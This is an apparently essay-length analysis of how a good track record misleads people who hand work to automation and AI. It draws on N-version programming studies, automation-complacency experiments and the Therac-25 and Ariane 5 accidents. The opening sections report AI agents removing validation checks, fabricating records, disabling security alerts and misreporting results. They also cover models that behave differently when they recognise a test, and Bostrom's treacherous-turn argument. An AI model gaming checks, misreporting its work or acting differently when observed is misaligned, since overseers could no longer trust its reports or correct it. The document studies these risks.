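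AI agents add a further difficulty because they produce part of their own record. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises a post by the AI company OpenAI about its safety audits. The audits found models that had removed validation checks that blocked them, and models that had fabricated records without telling the user. In an earlier case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent apparently misunderstood and switched off security notifications as well, so a later count of alerts would have been low and looked reassuring. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) points out that audits like these search deliberately for bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it occurs in real use.

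Even a careful reader can miscount a system's failures. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described testing Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, on tasks that offered a chance to cheat. An automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating. Relying on the model's own descriptions of its work, peralice at first took these marks for bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had reported numbers that differed from those in its code.

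### Copies make the same mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated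 that a million such cases would correspond to about twenty years of service.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times if their failures had been independent, but this happened 1,255 times. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

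The shared faults were mostly subtle mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds. More than one tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Programs from both universities failed on the same cases, so a shared teacher can't be the whole explanation. These results fit well with Littlewood and Strigini's idea that some inputs are hard for everyone.

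Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with student programmers and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They concluded that voting may deliver less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless. They also warned about the popular shortcut of testing two programs against each other and assuming that the answer is right whenever they agree, because two programs containing the same mistake can pass this test.

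Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

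Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 short programming problems and twelve AI models. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement there would have been if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all the programs in a group, voting gave less than 30% of the improvement possible with independent failures.

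Identical copies are the extreme case. Given the same input in the same state, they all succeed or all fail, so a second copy offers no protection against a fault in the design. Running more copies tests the design on more inputs only to the extent that their circumstances differ. A thousand identical cellar pumps in one town build up 10,000 pump-years in a decade, but they all go through the same ten winters and perhaps one great flood. If only a flood can trigger the fault, the whole record amounts to little more than one trial.

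### Systems that can tell a test from real use

In all these cases the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but some systems behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an advanced AI might do something similar without being programmed to. An AI whose goals conflict with those of the people in charge of it has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because they can switch it off or retrain it if it misbehaves. If it can work this out, it will cooperate only until nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this change of behaviour a *treacherous turn*. He imagined people watching AI systems become safer as they became smarter, and wrongly concluding that even smarter systems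 would be safe too.

A good record can't show whether an AI shares its operators' goals or is behaving well only until it can pursue different ones, because both kinds of AI would produce the same record. If an assessor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of the second kind, a million well-behaved actions will not reduce that estimate. They may even raise it slightly, by ruling out systems that are merely careless.

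Bostrom's argument assumes a lot, because the AI must have lasting goals of its own, understand its situation and never slip. AI systems improve gradually, so early attempts at deception would probably be clumsy and easy to catch. But if developers train away the attempts they catch, the ones that remain may be those they can't. The argument may also apply too broadly, since an employee with thirty honest years could be a patient fraud too. Employers still promote such people, though they also keep auditing the accounts. Bostrom's argument is therefore a reason to want evidence besides good behaviour and to ask whether AI systems can tell when people are testing them, but it isn't a reason to expect betrayal from a well-behaved system.

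AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that training had made models secretly act against instructions much less often. But the models also behaved better when they recognised a test, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the best model 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Some of this success may come from differences in format, because many of the tests were short exam-style questions and much of the real use was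 long coding sessions. Asking the question also suggests to the model that it may be seeing a test, a problem that *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had raised. One way to avoid this is to look in a model's internal activity for a signal that separates tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) did this for 15 models and found that the signal grew with the size of the model.

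*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition can diverge substantially. Some evidence from Anthropic's recent models does suggest an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

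In one small experiment, peralice added a line to a task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The models were also told about the test, and they may behave differently when they have to guess.

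Models can also do worse in a test than in real work. Infobae reports a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, that compared how six models performed in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57% to 84% of the test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones. Their success depended on which test they thought it was. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed in their reasoning that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions.

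So a test that a model recognises can make it look safer or less safe than it is, and nobody can correct the result without knowing which. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess an advanced model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the difference between behaviour in the test and in real use because they had logs of real use, but no such logs exist for a role that no model has yet filled.

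## Experiments on people who rely on dependable automation

When an automated system takes on a new role, its owners often keep someone to watch it and step in if it fails. The handover then depends on how well that person watches and whether they can still do the work themselves.

### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people are badly suited to noticing when automation goes wrong and taking over from it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where computers were replacing manual control. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can, which usually leaves the operators with those two tasks.

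Problems are hard to notice when they almost never occur. According to research going back to 1950, even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A plant can install alarms, but someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Bainbridge expected operators to neglect checking the alarms too once the equipment had worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

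Automation can also hide a fault. If a heater is slowly failing, the controller turns it up to keep the temperature steady, so the readings look normal until the heater reaches its limit. If a plant installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and keeps correcting. After years of monitoring, a once experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone facing a sudden failure has to act without an up-to-date picture of the plant.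 The process is probably also behaving oddly, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

Bainbridge mentioned a worry that automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If a plant runs safely for ten years under former manual operators, its safety record partly reflects any problems they caught. When people who have only ever monitored the plant replace them, the control room still has an operator, but that operator may not provide the same safeguard.

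### A steady record makes people less watchful

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described an experiment with 24 adults that appears to be the first of these two.

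The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while the automation watched four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge shifted from its normal position. Usually the automation detected this, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault. If it missed the fault, the participant had ten seconds to spot it and press a key.

For half the participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9. The researchers warned everyone that the automation was not completely reliable and told them to supervise it, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

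In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the people whose automation alternated caught significantly more of the faults it missed. After the fourth block they were catching more than 80%, while the detection rate with steady automation stayed low. For the last twenty minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The people who had used steady automation improved but did not catch up.

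People whose automation steadily caught 9 of 16 faults every ten minutes were not significantly more watchful than those whose automation caught 14 of 16, so extra practice at catching faults can't explain why the alternating group did better. The researchers proposed that people form a view of a device when they first use it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Changes in reliability seem to have kept people questioning it. If so, consistent performance, which is much of what makes a track record persuasive, also makes people worse at catching the automation's failures.

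When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught the failures very efficiently, and the reliability pattern no longer mattered. This suggests that the problem in the first experiment was competition for attention. But the sessions were short, and the automation still failed often enough to keep people occupied.

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman made the task more realistic by having the automation fail only once. People were more likely to miss the failure when they had other tasks to do, and on complex tasks they were more likely to miss it late in a session than early on. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" their monitoring. Monitoring also got worse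 as people gained experience with the system over three sessions, especially on the most demanding displays. As reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring declined. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on what appear to be the same studies, adds that the people who reported the most trust in automation were the poorest monitors overall.

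This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the level of reliability made no difference, but Parasuraman and colleagues compared automation that missed two faults every ten minutes with automation that missed seven. Even the better of these was far less reliable than most equipment in service. They warned that complacency could still limit performance if automation were 99% reliable or more, and Bailey and Scerbo's results support that warning.

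### Following advice that the instruments contradict

An automated adviser can lead people into two kinds of error. Psychologists call it an *error of omission* when the adviser misses a problem and the person does too, and an *error of commission* when the person follows a wrong instruction from the adviser without checking it or despite contradictory evidence.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told this group that the computer could make mistakes but that the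 gauges and map were always right.

The students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

In the experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students with the computer responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. On the 88 events where the computer did not fail, the averages were 83 and 72. Students without the computer did better only on the 12 events where it failed. The abstract's statement that people without the computer outperformed those with it describes only those 12 events. *Safety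 in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) said this disparity should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits.

Using the computer therefore gave the students about eleven more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it didn't. If a mistake on the twelve events where the computer failed is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on the other events, the students would have been better off without it.

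A more reliable computer changes this calculation greatly. Suppose it failed on one event in 10,000, its users caught none of those failures, and they gained as much as the students did on all other events. A mistake on a failed event would have to be nearly 1,300 times as serious as an ordinary one before the computer did more harm than good. For routine work, a very dependable aid is probably worth having even if nobody watches it properly. For a critical function, the ratio may well exceed 1,300, since a rare mistake might kill people when an ordinary one might only waste a few minutes.

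The students relied on the computer even though they underrated it. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed 81% on average, and they thought its instructions were wrong much more often than they actually were. People can consider a device fairly unreliable and still fail to check it, so asking operators whether they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they are supervising it.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. In earlier work, where people could see all the relevant information without effort, a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would follow a computer that the information contradicted. In their account, Skitka later found that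 the same belief was only weakly related to errors of commission. Attention seems to matter more than belief when evidence takes effort to find.

Pilots make these mistakes too. In a simulator study that Mosier and others reported in 1992, an electronic checklist wrongly told the crew to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of pilots using it did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

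### More automation, worse recoveries

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to see what happens as automation does more of a task. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and generally had less work to do. When the automation failed, they performed worse, and they were also less aware of what was going on.

The harm was most likely once automation went beyond helping people analyse information and chose actions for them, for example by recommending a treatment rather than highlighting a suspicious shadow on a scan for the doctor to interpret. The meta-analysis compared results by whether they were statistically significant, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

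An owner therefore can't learn much from routine performance about how people will cope with a failure. If a company gives its system more to do, the figures for output and workload can both improve even as its staff's ability to recover declines, and that decline will not appear in the record until the system fails.

### When it makes sense to look less often

Calling people complacent implies that they should have watched more closely, and Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove this. Someone with several things to watch ought to look least often at the one that rarely goes wrong, and will therefore miss some of its failures. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often people should have looked and then find that they looked less often.

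A simple model shows how much less often it can make sense to look. Suppose a system fails λ times an hour on average, each failure costs D per hour until someone notices, and each check costs c. A person who checks every T hours will discover a failure, on average, T/2 hours after it starts. If failures are rare, the total cost per hour is about

c/T + λDT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / λD)

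If a system fails a hundred times less often, a person should check it a tenth as often. Suppose a check costs £1 and an unnoticed failure costs £200 an hour. A system that fails once in 100 hours is then worth checking every hour, while one that fails once in 10,000 hours is worth checking every ten hours. Each failure of the better system goes unnoticed for an average of five hours instead of thirty minutes, and costs £1,000 instead of £100. But the total cost, including the checks, falls from £2 an hour to 20p. One would therefore expect even people who divide their attention perfectly to perform worse after a failure, as in the meta-analysis.

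This argument depends on knowing the failure rate, and a clean record only gives an upper bound on it. Suppose an operator checks every ten hours because the system used to fail once in 10,000 hours, but in its new role it fails once in 100 hours. The cost is then £10.10 an hour, about five times the cost with hourly checks. The model also assumes that harm builds up slowly enough for a check to limit it. If a failure does all its damage within ten seconds, checking every ten hours does not protect against it.

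The argument also doesn't fit the experiments very well. If people neglected the gauges to do better at another task, their performance on that task should have improved. The students in Skitka's experiment tracked their targets no better with the computer than without it. In the 1992 report, people with steady automation missed more failures than those with alternating automation, but the two groups did not differ significantly at tracking. However, nobody had told the participants how much a missed failure mattered, and they may have overestimated how much looking away from the joystick would hurt their tracking.

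Checking everything can also be a mistake. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which people did worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made all the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### From students to people at work

Many of these findings come from students and other volunteers who had little to lose. Skitka's participants were students fulfilling a course requirement. Someone responsible for a real aircraft would presumably try harder, so professionals may make such errors less often than these participants did.

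But professionals have also had much longer to learn that the equipment works. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Experience may offer some protection against errors of commission. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and others in which wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists, however, were more likely to follow the suggestions.

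Because the automation in these experiments failed so often, people almost certainly performed better than they would at work. Even in the most reliable condition of the 1992 report, the automation missed a fault every five minutes on average, and Skitka's computer was silent or wrong on 12 events in 100. The software that Littlewood and Strigini had in mind might not fail once in an operator's career. The participants had also heard in advance that the automation would make mistakes, a warning that years of smooth operation don't provide.

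Short sessions probably have the same effect. Parasuraman's participants spent two hours with the simulator in total, and Skitka's a little over one. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring kept getting worse over three sessions, so it may still have been declining when the other two experiments ended.

Other features of the experiments probably made failures harder to catch. The faults were silent and disappeared after ten seconds whether or not anyone responded, whereas many real failures set off an alarm, make a noise or bring complaints from customers. Participants also had no colleague to notice what they missed. The 40% miss rate among Skitka's students therefore may not apply to operators at work. The experiments are better evidence that monitoring declines as automation becomes steadier and more reliable.

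The number of tasks may matter less than the early results suggested. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer on scans or reading heart traces. This may be because reading a scan requires judgement. A person can see at a glance that a pointer is out of range, but a radiologist checking the computer has to redo most of the work.

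### Losing the ability to take over

The 1992 report also tested Bainbridge's idea that people lose the skills they stop using. Another 24 adults took part in this separate experiment. Eighteen of them did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, let the computer take over one task for the next ten, and then did everything by hand again, repeating the sequence four times. The other six, a comparison group, did all three tasks by hand throughout. The researchers found no significant loss of performance when people went back to manual control. With only six people in each group, they could easily have missed a small loss, and ten minutes is hardly long enough to lose a skill.

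In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published evidence covering a longer period, from four medical centres in Poland that had begun to use AI in colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. After the centres introduced it, doctors still carried out some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points.

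This observational study compared different patients at different times, so a change in who came for an examination or in how busy the doctors were could account for some or all of the drop. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost the ability to spot adenomas or merely looked less carefully, or whether they would recover after a few weeks without the AI. Still, these were experienced doctors, and the drop appeared within months, much sooner than most people would expect a practised skill to fade.

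If the drop is real, a hospital that evaluates the AI by comparing aided with unaided examinations will overestimate the benefit, because its doctors have become worse at working unaided. The doctors will also be a weaker backup than they were when the hospital decided to rely on the AI, and neither problem will show up in the AI's record.

Not every loss of skill matters. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that being slower at mental arithmetic is acceptable because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They worry more about language models, which can affect writing, reasoning and judgement at once. People also need these abilities to tell when a model is wrong.

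### Language models as advisers

Participants in the earlier experiments could check the automation against a gauge or a map that gave the right answer. A language model's answer may be partly right, and there may be nothing comparable to check it against. Ibrahim and colleagues add that models' answers tend to be fluent and confident whether or not they are right, and that models' statements of how certain they are can't be relied on. This suggests that a language model's mistakes will be harder to catch than a wrong instruction in a flight simulator.

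Qazi and colleagues tested this on 44 doctors in Pakistan, in a randomised trial released as a preprint in 2025. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with access to advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received only correct advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but the wrong advice considerably lowered the scores of qualified doctors who had been taught about the weaknesses of these models.

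The study compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. As Skitka's experiment illustrates, an adviser can cause many errors when it is wrong and still improve the overall score. Whether a model helps overall depends on how often it errs in real use, and an error rate of 50% is presumably far higher than a hospital would tolerate.

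People also pay less attention to this kind of system over time. Anthropic's paid testers were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after fifty or more permission prompts than early in a session.

### People who decide whether to delegate

The managers who decide whether to hand control to an automated system usually work from a summary of its past performance rather than watching the gauges themselves. They have to decide what the successes and failures in that summary mean.

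In an experiment on near misses that Dillon and Tinsley published in 2008, people read about a manager of an unmanned space mission who had made some questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in all three versions of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and in the third, the near miss, survived a problem only because the spacecraft happened to be in a lucky position. People rated the manager in the near miss much closer to the one whose mission succeeded than to the one whose mission failed. In other experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than those who did not.

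A near miss can be reassuring if a second barrier stopped the accident as its designers intended, because the event is evidence that the barrier works. But a near miss that ended safely only by luck is evidence of danger. A record of only "no harm" doesn't distinguish the two, so the cellar pump's owner could count two rescues with a broom handle as successes.

Seeing an automated system fail has the opposite effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published five experiments in 2015 in which people chose whether to base their forecasts on an algorithm or on human judgement, and were paid according to accuracy. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

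One reason may be that people start out expecting too much from machines. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Dzindolet and others as evidence that people tend to credit machines with superior abilities. In that study, people predicted how an automated aid would perform compared with a human assistant. When a machine makes its first mistake, someone who expected it to be perfect may overlook that it is still better than the alternative.

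Statistically, one failure should usually change an assessor's mind much less than that. It raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate by roughly 60%, from the 3/n of the rule of three to about 4.7/n. That might rule out a system that had barely met its target, but a machine with a tenth of a person's error rate would still be better than the person. A failure should matter more if it reveals something new, such as a fault that every copy shares or an untested condition. Dietvorst's algorithms made ordinary forecasting errors that anyone should expect, so abandoning them was hard to justify.

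Horowitz and Kahn tested for both over-reliance on AI advice and aversion to it in a 2024 experiment on national security decisions. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft in a simulated task and could change their answers after a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Describing the adviser as highly competent also affected people's decisions, so its reputation mattered before they had seen much of its work. The participants were members of the public, and military officers with training and real responsibility might behave differently.

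These findings suggest that support for delegation could change suddenly. While a system has no visible failures, people tend to count lucky escapes as successes and watch it less closely, so they may become more confident than the evidence justifies. One visible failure may then lead them to abandon a system that is still better than what it replaced. If an organisation waits for that failure before reconsidering, the people who could once do the work by hand may have retired or be out of practice.

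## Accident reports on industrial machines and plants

When a failure kills people or wrecks a plant, investigators may spend years working out how it happened. They study real equipment and people who had a great deal to lose, and sometimes trace the accident to a few lines of code or a missing padlock. Their reports are therefore good evidence of how a safe track record can mislead.

Accident reports can't show how often trusting a good track record turns out well, because nobody investigates the factories where nothing happened. Suppose 1,000 factories each remove a backup because the main system has never failed, and five of them have an accident. Investigators will write five reports and find misplaced trust in every one. If only ten factories had removed the backup and five had an accident, the reports could look just the same, even though the accident rate would be one in two instead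 of one in 200.

Investigators are also better at establishing how a machine failed than why people made the decisions that led to the failure. A memory chip may survive a crash and show which calculation failed. But engineers may have left out a safeguard because they trusted the system's track record, because they wanted to save money or because nobody thought about it, and investigators often have to guess the reason from letters and minutes. They also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time.

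### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, a later version of the account, that there was never an official investigation. She and Turner inferred much of what they wrote about AECL's working methods from correspondence.

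AECL and a French company had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a computer to machines that already worked without one. The computer only made the machines more convenient to use. Both models kept their hardware interlocks, circuits and mechanical devices that stop the beam when something is out of place. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the interlocks. A single programmer had developed the software over several years from the Therac-6 program, and it also included routines from the Therac-20.

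The main danger came from combining two kinds of treatment in one machine. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, the machine needs a beam about 100 times as strong, which hits a target and then passes through a filter that evens it out. A turntable moves the right equipment into place. If the strong beam comes on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient can receive a huge dose.

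In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysts left out remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. They considered only hardware faults and random disturbances in the computer, and put the probability that it would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been through 2,700 hours of testing. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no failures occurred in those hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 900 hours.

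### Eight seconds in Tyler, Texas

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the patient was due to receive electrons. She noticed and corrected it within seconds. Leveson and Turner explain what the software did, based on AECL's own description:

1. The operator had selected X-rays and moved down the form to the command line at the bottom. The program recorded that data entry was complete, although all it knew was that the cursor had reached the last line.
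2. The data-entry routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began setting a group of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. During those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor back up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom line.
4. A delay routine, which ran several times while the magnets were being prepared, should have noticed the edit. But it looked for edits only while a particular flag was on, and it turned that flag off at the end of its own first run.
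5. With the magnets ready, the data-entry routine saw that data entry was marked complete and moved on. It did not look up the settings again.
6. Another part of the program, running at the same time, did read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.

The screen and the turntable were now set for electrons, but the beam was still set for X-rays. The program does not appear to have compared these settings.

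When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose far below the prescribed one because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors. She was used to harmless stops (a therapist at another clinic reported 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days), so she pressed the key to continue. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she couldn't hear or see the patient trying to get up. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months after the accident.

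AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. The centre started using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the beam fatally injured another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they found that the malfunction depended on the speed of the editing. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will.

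The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident. The fault occurred only when the operator corrected an entry within eight seconds, and the operator had become faster at typing with experience. So the conditions of use probably changed over those two years, even though nobody altered the machine. The early months, when the operator was slower, were therefore weaker evidence of the machine's safety in the later ones.

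### The same fault in the older machine

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, checked whether the Therac-20 had the same fault as the Therac-25. His centre used a Therac-20 to teach students. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. Borger found that the students were editing the form in unusual ways, and that some sequences of edits triggered the fault. Separate protective circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam off, so the only result was a blown fuse.

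Accident reports rarely contain a comparison as good as this one, between two machines with the same fault, only one of which had the safeguard. Anyone who judged the Therac-20's software by the number of injured patients would have found its record perfect. Its failures appeared as blown fuses, which people treated as an electrical nuisance. This doesn't prove that AECL removed the interlocks because of the Therac-20's record. The company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.

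### How a clean record survived several accidents

AECL's handling of complaints is better evidence of misplaced trust in a track record. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and engineers told him it could not. After the next overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not make the switch fail. It then claimed that a modification had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

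In early 1986, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a patient with striped burns. AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, even though it knew about the injury in Hamilton. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected the machine, partly because of the claimed improvement in safety. The supposedly clean record had become a reason to reject evidence of new accidents, which then stayed off the record.

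All three patients who died from their overdoses were treated after AECL learned of the Hamilton injury. A proper investigation of that accident, or the independent turntable check that a consultant recommended soon afterwards, might have saved them. Leveson and Turner also blame poor software engineering and unrealistic risk assessments. Overconfidence in the software was one cause among several, and AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries seems at least as important. Regulators could not easily correct this, because American hospitals did not have to report such incidents at the time. A later study by Congress's auditors found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

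The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, had a different software cause, so repairing the Tyler fault would not have prevented it. The program added one to a counter each time it ran through its setup test, and skipped the check of the turntable's position whenever the counter was zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator happened to give the "set" command when the counter had returned to zero.

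The FDA eventually required hardware interlocks. FDA official Ed Miller wrote that nobody could be certain every dangerous software fault had been found, but that he was confident the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. AECL's revised safety analysis still assigned the same failure rate to every kind of software error, and justified that rate by citing the software's "historical performance". Leveson and Turner compared this to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability.

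### Ariane 5 and the limits of Ariane 4's record

AECL's record was incomplete, but even an accurate record may not apply to a new job. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the start of its ignition sequence on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), attributes the failure to an error in software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

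The software ran in two identical units that measured the rocket's position and movement. Part of it aligned the units' sensors before launch. On earlier Arianes, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They had used it for this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but it stayed in the software.

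The program calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained horizontal speed fast enough to exceed that limit during those 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 gained it five times as fast.

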